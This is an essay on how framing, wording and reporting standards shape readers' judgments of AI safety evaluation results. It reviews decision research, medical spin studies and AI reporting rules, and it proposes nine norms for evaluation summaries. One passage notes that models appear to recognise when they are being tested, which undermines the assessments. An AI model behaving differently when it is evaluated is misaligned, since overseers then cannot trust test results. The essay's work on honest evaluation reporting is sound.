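Decision researchers have usually judged framing effects by description invariance, which requires equivalent descriptions to lead to equal choices. Tversky and colleagues called this principle "normatively unassailable", as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) recount in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. The argument is that someone who cares about outcomes should respond to what will happen, which the wording doesn't change. If an official would approve a model that "refused 98%" but reject one that "answered 2%", she would be making opposite decisions about the same product, so one decision must be wrong by her own standards.

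A reader who obeyed this principle would respond the same way to "98% refused" and "2% answered". Most people don't obey it, but Kahneman and Tversky thought people wanted to. They described people as puzzled by their own conflicting answers to the disease problem and eager to be consistent.

People do not always regard their different responses to two framings as a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Frisch of people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. In one experiment, 69% of them agreed afterwards that they should have treated the versions alike, and in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues also asked people to rate how lean some ground beef was when it was labelled "85% lean" and when it was labelled "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the researchers then put the labels side by side and explained that only the wording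 differed, just 15% of participants changed their ratings.

Arguments made little difference either. After reading a case for description invariance and a case against it, participants moved slightly towards thinking that different ratings were reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the arguments may have affected this. Still, participants may have had a reason for sticking to their answers.

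### What a choice of words gives away

McKenzie and Nelson (2003) proposed such a reason in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*. A speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions tends to depend on a reference point, such as an earlier level. Speakers are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about how full it was before. For a test result, the reference point might be a typical score or the previous model's score.

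*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "98% refused" and "2% answered" are logically equivalent, but they may not be information equivalent.

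In an experiment described in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie asked participants to roll a six-sided die six times and then describe the outcome. Some participants had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had weighted some of the dice to make unexpected results common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people with one black side reported how often black had come up, compared with 36% of the people with five black sides. Three black rolls in six is more than expected from a die with one black side, but fewer than expected from a die with five.

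Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had been full when the researchers asked for "a half-empty cup" than when they asked for "a half-full cup". Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

The logic is ordinary Bayesian inference. Let *C* mean that a model refuses more harmful requests than its rivals do. If evaluators are more likely to lead with refusals when *C* is true, then

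P(*C* | "98% refused") > P(*C* | "2% answered")

If evaluators behaved like the people with the dice, they would lead with refusals 83% of the time when a model was better than its rivals and 36% of the time when it was worse. A reader who began with even odds that the model was better should then raise that probability to 70% after reading "98% refused" and lower it to 21% after reading "2% answered", so responding identically to both would mean ignoring evidence.

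This inference can produce a framing effect by itself. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and others in which people valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". Other people read one of those descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. The researchers passed these estimates to new participants, who all read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. The new participants still valued him more if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", because people who read that description tended to think typical players did worse.

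People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because, like the Danes who had worked at a hospital, they already knew what was typical. The same people showed the full effect on a medical question.

The argument doesn't justify framing effects in general, because the evidence is thin for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie found that 81% of people who preferred the certain option in the disease problem described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that such clues would justify the reversal Tversky and Kahneman observed.

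A more serious problem for AI evaluations is that the inference works only if the writer's choice of framing depends on the result. If a developer always leads with refusals, that choice gives readers no information about the result. They may still conclude that a 98% refusal rate is unusually good, even if the previous model's rate was 99%. Readers can therefore reason sensibly from a literally neutral sentence and still reach a false belief.

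### Bermúdez and conflicting values

In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that different responses to two descriptions can be rational even when the reader knows they describe the same thing and learns nothing new from the wording. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will is murdering his daughter. Bermúdez holds that each description highlights something Agamemnon is right to care about, and that a person who could see the choice in only one way would understand it less well.

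The modern equivalent might be an official deciding whether to allow the release of a model that finds security holes. She can describe the decision as helping small firms protect themselves or as handing a tool to criminals. If she favours release under the first description and opposes it under the second, Bermúdez would say she has noticed a real conflict between her values.

Bermúdez defended the idea again in a 2022 article, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 27 commentaries. One reply to his argument is that Agamemnon has conflicting reasons rather than conflicting preferences. Everyone facing a hard choice has reasons on both sides. Once Agamemnon sees that the sacrifice and the murder are the same act, he should weigh all the reasons together and either prefer the act or not.

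Another reply is that the official may have no preference. McKenzie and colleagues point out that description invariance assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Real preferences are often vaguer. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact maximum price, so buying it for $15 and declining to buy it are both reasonable. If the official's values don't settle whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks, neither decision is a mistake, and it is not irrational for the official to be swayed by the wording. McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to Bermúdez, but they note that the theory of such conflicts is unsettled and that he does not explain the disease problem this way.

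I find the point about incomplete preferences convincing, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about policy. If either decision is reasonable and the wording determines which one an official makes, then whoever drafted the summary has made the decision. This is a problem even if the official reasoned faultlessly, because voters didn't choose the drafter.

Bermúdez's argument is also limited because it applies best to emphasis framing, where each account appeals to a different value. "98% refused" and "2% answered" both describe how often a model gives harmful answers, so it is hard to see what different values they would appeal to.

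### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers who write about inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, doubt that evaluators can cleanly separate obtaining a result from choosing words for it. The discussion so far has treated these as separate steps, with the result coming first.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, even for a scientist with no interest in the outcome. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An evaluator who writes that a model "does not provide meaningful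 uplift" also makes a value judgment, because the burden of proof in uplift studies depends on which mistake would be worse.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept hypotheses themselves. One of his reasons was that no single standard of evidence could suit everyone who uses the result. For example, a hospital and a video game studio might consider using the same model, and a harmful answer would do far more damage at the hospital. An evaluator who calls the model "safe" chooses one standard for both, instead of reporting a probability and letting each apply its own.

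Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 90% probable must accept that 90% is the right figure, again on incomplete evidence. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 90% confident of something doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about one's confidence.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) made an objection that is harder to answer. Scientists make uncertain decisions long before they calculate a probability, including decisions about what to record as data. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, and not counting it risks missing a carcinogen. Jeffrey's probability would depend on how the pathologists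 had classified those slides.

AI evaluators also have to classify borderline cases. If a model fully answers 20 of 1,000 harmful requests and partly answers another 15, its failure rate is 2% or 3.5%, depending on whether partial answers count as failures. AILuminate favors false alarms over missed dangers. That may well be right for a safety benchmark, but it means that even a score reported without comment reflects a judgment about which error is worse.

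Evaluators can still follow a weaker version of Jeffrey's advice. They can publish both 2% and 3.5%, along with the scoring rule, so that the hospital can count partial answers and the game studio can ignore them. They can't report alternative results for every choice they made, such as which harms to test and when to stop trying new prompts, but they can for the few choices that change the result most.

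Inductive risk also doesn't justify choosing the most alarming wording. The danger of missing a harmful model can be a reason to count partial answers, but not to report "2% answered" instead of "98% refused", because both rest on the same evidence.

### Showing both descriptions

An obvious remedy is to print both halves of the percentage. Godi, in *Beyond Nudging* (2019), calls this mixed framing and considers it "the archetype of neutral information". American shoppers already see it on ground beef. A 2010 rule lets producers advertise the lean percentage of beef that doesn't qualify as low-fat if they also print the fat percentage.

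The experiments mostly suggest that showing both descriptions reduces framing effects, but the size of the reduction varies. Godi tabulates six medical studies. In four, people who saw both descriptions gave answers between those of people who saw only the positive one and people who saw only the negative one. However, only Druckman's 2001 study, which used a version of the disease problem, clearly distinguished the group that saw both from the other two groups. The order of the two descriptions seemed to matter in a study of a human papillomavirus vaccine, but three other studies that tested order found no difference.

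Godi then surveyed about 800 American adults, who rated how likely they were to buy five products. The petrol prices included a discount for cash, a surcharge for credit cards, or both. The table shows which differences were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Product | Positive and negative differ? | Both and negative differ? | Both and positive differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground beef | Yes | Yes | No |
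| Soup | Yes, but people preferred the "negative" wording | No | Yes |
| Petrol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yogurt | No | No | No |
| T-shirts | No | No | No |

Godi concludes that mixed framing gives intermediate results and is therefore the most neutral option, but the test statistics suggest that people who saw both descriptions responded more like those who saw the more attractive one, for all three products where wording mattered. For soup, the more attractive description was the percentage of fat, perhaps because people expect fatty soup to taste better. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival rates, with or without mortality rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality rates. In one of the studies Godi tabulates, however, McNeil, Pauker and Tversky found that answers to the mixed description were closer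 to those for the negative one. If the more common pattern holds for AI, readers will respond to "98% refused and 2% answered" more as they would to "98% refused" than to "2% answered".

A bigger problem is that an answer in the middle isn't necessarily an informed one. If both descriptions make readers too relaxed, one slightly less than the other, the average response will still be too relaxed. To show that mixed framing had a neutral effect, Godi would have needed to know what shoppers would buy if they fully understood the products.

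The basketball experiment suggests that readers need a comparator. Its last group of participants read both percentages, but their opinion of the player still depended on what they had read about typical players. Someone who reads that a model refused 98% of requests can work out the other 2%, but not that the previous model refused 99%. An evaluator with room for only one more number should therefore usually give the comparator rather than the complement. Choosing the comparator is also a framing decision, as the DeepSeek evaluation showed, but leaving it out doesn't avoid the problem, because readers will guess one.

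### Fixing the format before the results

Evaluators can also decide how to present a result before they know what it is. This prevents them from switching from rates to ratios because the ratio turned out to be dramatic. If they would have led with the refusal rate whatever the result, readers can't infer anything about the model from that choice, so "98% refused" and "2% answered" give them the same information. But readers have to know about the commitment, or they will keep treating the wording as a clue.

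A commitment also has to cover everything a reader will see. For example, CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not to which of them it would put in its chart.

Even committing fully to a format in advance doesn't guarantee that the format is fair. A developer could promise today to publish only refusal rates for the next ten years, which would treat good and bad models alike but make both look rather good. AILuminate's grades also follow fixed rules, yet the middle one is called "Good". Fixing the format stops writers from adapting their words to the result, but they can still choose a format at the start that gives a convenient impression. It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the format. If a developer and a critic had to agree on one before the test, each would have a reason to resist a format that favoured the other.

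### Informing and persuading

*Five Rules for Evidence Communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the writer's aims. Its first rule is to inform, not persuade. The others are to offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence and warn people in advance about misinformation.

Informing readers can change their opinions just as persuading them can, and a good account of a bad result ought to worry them. The two aims differ in how the writer measures success. A writer who wants to inform should be satisfied if readers can say how many requests the model answered, how that compares with other models and how certain the figures are, even if some of them then buy the model and others ban it. A writer who wants to persuade succeeds only if readers make the decision the writer favors, however well they understand the test.

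Outsiders can't easily verify a writer's intentions, and a sincere writer can still mislead people, as the institute with the refusal-rate template did. But an evaluator can test whether readers understand a report. The evaluator could give a draft to 50 legislative aides, ask them what the test found, and rewrite the passages the aides misunderstood.

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends descriptions to advocates partly for their effect on public opinion. In three online experiments with 7,867 American adults, it randomly assigned people to read a short message about AI or no message, then measured their understanding and their support for policies to prevent AI from causing harm. It also conducted interviews and group discussions.

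The institute recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, explaining that AI isn't conscious, using the verb "echo" for the way AI reproduces social biases, and appealing to justice. Some of this is informative. Participants in a pilot survey became less likely to believe certain misconceptions about AI after reading a definition, so they understood it better, whatever they think about regulation. But the institute recommends saying that AI isn't conscious partly because this pushes people's "existential fears" into the background, leaving more room to discuss the social harms that concern advocates. It adds that this wording could make AI seem more objective than it is, and advises advocates to combine it with an explanation of bias.

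This is reasonable advice for a campaign, and the institute is open about its goals. But its experiments can't identify a neutral description, because they compare each message with no message. They show whether a message changed people's views, but not whether it brought those views closer to what people would think if they knew more.

An evaluator who borrowed these techniques would calm or alarm readers regardless of what the evaluation found. Suppose AISI had opened its account of the Mythos 5 incident by explaining that AI is a computer process for finding patterns and has no awareness. Few people would dispute this, but it would have calmed readers before they learned about the fake accounts, and it would have calmed them just as much if the attack had succeeded. An opening about powerful companies and injustice would have alarmed them just as reliably, even in a report on a model that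 had passed every test.

Before publishing, evaluators could test their reporting style by writing up an invented good result and an invented bad one in that style and showing each to a different group of readers. If both groups come away equally worried, their worry comes from the style rather than the result.

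## Reporting norms for evaluators

Evaluators who want to choose a reporting format before they see their results can borrow from several published standards. Nearly all cover what to disclose, and few cover how to word the two or three sentences that most decision makers will read. Medicine has had reporting standards for decades, including one for short summaries, and researchers there have measured how well they work.

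### What the standards require

The most detailed checklist for AI is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards. Under the standard, developers should give the number of questions, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the uncertainty and a comparison with human performance. They should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong and report any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy most of it and still draw a doubtful conclusion.

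Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all helped write STREAM, checked three system cards from spring 2025 against it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The cards, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of the time. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were only partly met, and seven were met by none. Reporting on individual tests was less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for a single test was 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google.

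Some omissions could change a reader's conclusion. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether its level was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress. But on the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

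The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, wrote the AEF-1 standard mainly to protect their independence. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. SecureBio, which helped to draft it, keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its own reports. Developers see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed the Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for "full editorial control" and for evaluators to explain where their conclusions differ from the company's.

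These rules specify who words a summary but not how to word it, and in practice even who words it is unsettled. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR disclosed this process, but readers still can't tell which organisation wrote which words.

Governments have begun to publish guidance too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), covers AI evaluations in general and recommends that evaluators state the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest, and give a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. This is the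 closest any of the guidance comes to governing interpretation, but evaluators can still put a bare ratio in the first sentence.

The Canadian post accompanies *Best Practice*, the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. AISI (2026) announced the guide in July. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and record whether safeguards were on. It does not cover the interpretation of results, refusal tests, tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave or studies of human uplift, categories that include most of the evaluations described so far.

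In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on draft voluntary practices, including some for analysing and reporting results. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can misstate the uncertainty.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, focuses more on who should see which information. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes giving the public the main findings, the study's limitations and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. Trusted experts would also see detailed methods and interpretation, while only those responsible for fixing specific vulnerabilities would see them. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the public might learn little more than the overall risk level. There is a good safety reason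 for this, but the public would see more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones. The Forum also wants example tasks "properly framed" to show that they are low-risk, which is one of the few instructions about framing in any of these documents.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

Developers of the most capable models also have legal duties to report. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the compulsory AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report that justifies accepting the model's risks and states the safety margin. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is close to the STREAM criterion on proving a conclusion wrong, which none of the three system cards met. However, the full report goes to officials,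 and the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code outlines what the summary should contain but doesn't regulate its wording.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger the public, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

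SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. A true statement can mislead, so the rule can apply to framing as well as to false claims. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it covers only dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would probably not cover a chatbot maker that advertised "98% refused" after an ordinary safety test.

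| Standard | What it applies to | Does it cover the wording of the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, 2025 | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Slightly: conclusions must connect with the evidence |
| AEF-1, 2025 | Independence of outside evaluators | Who controls it, not how to word it |
| Canadian guidance, 2026 | AI evaluations in general | Partly: intervals and limitations |
| International network, 2026 | Automated capability tests | No |
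| Frontier Model Forum tiers | Biological evaluations | Only for example tasks |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Model reports to the AI Office | No |
| SB 53, in force 2026 | Public reports on catastrophic risk | It bans materially misleading statements |

More laws may follow. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

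### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A recent disagreement between Anthropic and METR shows how much discretion disclosure rules leave. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

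METR read the private version and calculated from one of the main indicators that the factor was 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but a policymaker would infer from "roughly two" that Anthropic may already have reached the threshold, and from "less than two" that it has not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold.

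Requiring more disclosures would not necessarily have helped, because Anthropic could have put them in the body of the report and kept the same sentence at the top. A rule that the headline must include the range of the estimate would have helped, because a hypothetical range of "between 1.5 and 2.5" can't be reported as "not yet 2".

### Spin in medical abstracts

In medicine, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials published in December 2006, none of which had found a statistically significant difference on its main outcome. In 42 of the 72 abstracts (58%), the conclusions had spin, for instance by stressing a favourable result on some other outcome. Thirteen of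 the titles (18%) also had spin.

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether this affects doctors in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*, a randomised trial. They rewrote 30 abstracts to remove spin and gave 300 clinicians either an original or a rewritten version. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 after reading spin and 2.9 after reading the rewritten version. The difference of 0.71 points (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35) is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of a typical attribute framing effect. Those who read spin also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they noticed something was wrong but didn't fully correct for it.

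Patients seem to be more easily swayed. Boutron and colleagues (2019) compared news stories with and without spin in three later trials, each with 300 patients or carers. Spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points on the same kind of scale.

A Japanese experiment suggests that readers can resist an overstated conclusion when the results beside it are complete. In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 622 primary care doctors to read an abstract with an overstated conclusion or a corrected one. Both versions clearly reported the main outcome in the results section. The overstatement raised the perceived benefit by only 0.07 points (−0.28 to 0.42), and doctors who read it considered the conclusion less valid. The comparison between the two trials gives only some support for this explanation because they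 differed in other ways. Few legislators have a doctor's training in reading results, so the protection might be weaker for them.

### Whether the rules work

CONSORT for Abstracts, published in 2008, lists what a trial summary should contain. For the main outcome, researchers should give a result for each group, the estimated effect and its precision. A summary that gave only "12 times more likely" would not meet this standard. The full CONSORT guideline also recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes.

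Reporting guidelines have improved reporting mainly where editors enforced them. *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) assessed 955 abstracts from five leading journals. In the journals whose editors actively enforced the CONSORT guideline, abstracts immediately included an average of 1.5 more of the nine items tracked. After 23 months they averaged 5.4 items, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. The journals that didn't enforce the guideline showed no such improvement.

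More complete abstracts are not necessarily fair ones. The CONSORT guideline specifies which numbers researchers should include, but gives much less guidance on which claim to lead with. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison et al., 2020) examined 116 trials from 2012 to 2017 without a significant main result and found spin in 49% of the abstracts' conclusions, compared with 58% in the 2006 sample. The two samples cover different fields, so the difference doesn't measure progress, but spin was still common years after the guideline appeared.

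Press releases matter to journalists at least as much as abstracts do. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. A third of the press releases made stronger causal claims than the papers, and 40% gave readers more direct advice.

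| Kind of exaggeration | News stories with it when the press release had it | When the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 86% | 10% |

Journalists may have copied exaggerated claims from press releases, or scientists may have told them the same thing in interviews. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams et al., 2019) tested the effect of press releases by randomly suggesting changes to 312 of them before publication. Press officers often ignored the suggestions, and comparing the groups as randomly assigned showed little difference. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time with the suggestions and 52% without them. Comparing the releases by the wording they actually used gave 60% against 32%, but that comparison is no longer random. When a press release included a caveat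 about cause and effect, 20% of news stories included one too, compared with almost none otherwise.

In the same trial, press releases whose headlines and claims matched the evidence got news coverage as often as the others, at 55% in both groups, though press officers often worry that accuracy reduces coverage. An evaluator who avoids exaggeration may therefore lose little attention, at least on health topics.

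The "12 times more likely" figure from CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation was repeated much more widely than the caveats in the full report. AI evaluators should therefore apply reporting norms to the press release and the first paragraph, not only to the technical report.

### Nine norms

The evidence in this and earlier sections supports nine norms for a short summary, some more strongly than others. Nobody has tested these norms on decision makers reading AI evaluations, so all the ratings below are for evidence from other fields or from simple arithmetic.

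| Norm | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Give counts with denominators | Four successes in four tests fit true rates from 40% to 100%, and 20 in 20 would fit a much narrower range | Strong arithmetically, but readers may still neglect the denominator |
| Put both rates beside any ratio | In 35 medical studies, relative figures persuaded people more than absolute ones | Strong for the bias, moderate for the remedy |
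| Name the comparator and its version | Readers who lack a typical score infer one from the wording | Moderate |
| Give both frames | Six medical studies and a consumer survey mostly found answers in between | Weak |
| Give an interval | Ranges cost little trust among 5,780 people, but policymakers gave them too little weight | Strong that it does little harm, weak that it is enough |
| Print a range beside each probability word | Over 10,000 people in 24 countries read the words more accurately with one | Strong, though many still misread them |
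| State which safeguards were on | Four models ranked differently on knowledge and on compliance | Strong logically, untested on readers |
| State what the result does not show | A fifth of news stories repeated caveats that were in the press release | Moderate |
| Fix the summary format in advance | Enforced abstract rules led to fuller reporting | Moderate for enforced formats, untested for AI |

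If space runs out, the second frame is the one to drop, since readers can work it out for themselves.

The note on what a result does not show should be specific to the test, unlike MLCommons' standard caution about its grades. It should address the mistake readers are most likely to make. For GAO, the note would have been "these tests do not show which chatbot is safer". For a test of a model's behaviour, evaluators might note that the model appeared to recognise the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models' ability to recognise tests undermines the assessments required under both the AI Act and SB 53.

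The ninth norm has a precedent in the international network's guide, whose definition of preregistration includes approving a draft report of the results before testers start setting up the model. Applying this to a summary means writing every sentence beforehand, with blanks for the numbers.

ISED cautions that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation, and AISI lists how flexible report templates should be among the network's open questions. Both concerns apply more to rules for long technical reports, which have to suit very different tests, than to a rule for a single paragraph, which leaves the rest of the document free.

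### A model summary

Here is how a summary of the invented result from the first section, 20 answers to 1,000 harmful requests, could follow all nine norms, assuming the tester left the safeguards on:

> Model B very likely (over 90% chance) answers harmful requests more often than its predecessor, Model A, though both refuse nearly all of them. With its normal safeguards on, Model B answered 20 of 1,000 test requests (2%) and refused 980 (98%). Model A answered 10 of 1,000 (1%). The observed rate doubled, rising by one percentage point (95% interval from −0.1 to +2.2 points). Testers sent each request once, so the results do not cover attackers who keep trying. The results also do not show how often real users make such requests, or whether the answers would help anyone cause harm. Only full answers counted as failures. The testers set this scoring rule and the report format before testing.

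"Very likely" here means a chance of about 97% that Model B's true rate is higher. The difference of one percentage point is 1.84 times its standard error of 0.54 points, which gives 97% if the testers began with no view about which model was safer. If some requests were paraphrases of others, halving the effective sample size, the chance would still be about 90%.

The change can be "very likely" real even though the interval includes zero, because only a small part of the interval lies below zero. A writer who reported "no significant change" would have hidden that a rise was very likely, and one who reported only "doubled" would have hidden that the rise might be close to zero.

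The summary doesn't call the model safe or unsafe, because nobody in the example had set a threshold. If the developer had promised in advance to withhold any model that answered more than 1% of requests, the first sentence should report that Model B failed, because the interval for its own rate, 1.3% to 3.1%, is entirely above that limit.

### Readers who want a verdict

The summary is short enough for a busy official. It takes about half a minute to read at an ordinary speed, and its first sentence gives the conclusion of the comparison. If there is room for only one line, "It answered 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and its predecessor answered 10 of 1,000" gives both counts, both denominators and the comparator in 14 words, which is only slightly longer than some of the headlines about GAO's tests.

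Most officials probably want to be told "safe" or "unsafe". An evaluator can say that only by deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is the official's job. It is better for the official, or a law, to set the threshold before the test. The evaluator can then begin the report with "passed" or "failed" without having to decide what risk is acceptable.

### Details that are dangerous to publish

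Some details should stay secret because they would help attackers, such as prompts that defeat a safeguard and test questions about weapons. None of the nine norms requires publishing either. A count, a comparator and an interval reveal almost nothing about how to repeat an attack. When a detail matters to the conclusion but can't be public, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the system card.

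Occasionally a result is itself dangerous to publish, for example if it reveals that a named model is unusually helpful with a particular pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum suggests keeping specific vulnerabilities private until the developer has fixed them, or for a set time such as 12 months. Delaying the details is better than leaving the summary permanently vague, because people can eventually check what the evaluator wrote.

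In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Slowing rivals down may serve safety too, so this isn't necessarily a pretext, but readers still have to take the conclusion largely on trust. METR sensibly published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A summary can do the same in one sentence, by stating that the conclusion depends on unpublished evidence and who decided to withhold it.

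### Compliance in form only

Developers and evaluators could also formally meet every norm and still mislead people. In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in the *COMPare* project, compared the outcomes reported in 67 trials with those the researchers had registered in advance. The five leading journals that published the trials all endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, yet 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

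Checklists can also miss the conflicts of interest they are meant to catch. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the AEF-1 checklist's question covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer. One person on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the recorded answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the talks, but someone who read only the checklist would not have known about them. Policies in other fields cover a longer period. The journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

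The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they choose. GAO's and CAISI's tests are counterexamples, but the description fits most of what appears in system cards.

Reporting norms should be easy to check. Anyone can see whether a ratio has its two rates beside it, and anyone with the counts can recalculate the uncertainty interval. Whether a report is "balanced" or "transparent" is much harder to check. Hopewell and colleagues' results suggest that someone must also reject summaries that don't comply, as journal editors did. AI has no equivalent of those editors, but a government department could reject non-compliant reports when it buys AI products, and a newspaper could decline to print a ratio until the evaluator supplies the rates.

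Outside assessors could also judge how developers word their claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on each. An assessor evaluating the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" would have to decide whether the evidence supported that phrase, and a developer who expected such a ruling would have a reason to choose more accurate wording.
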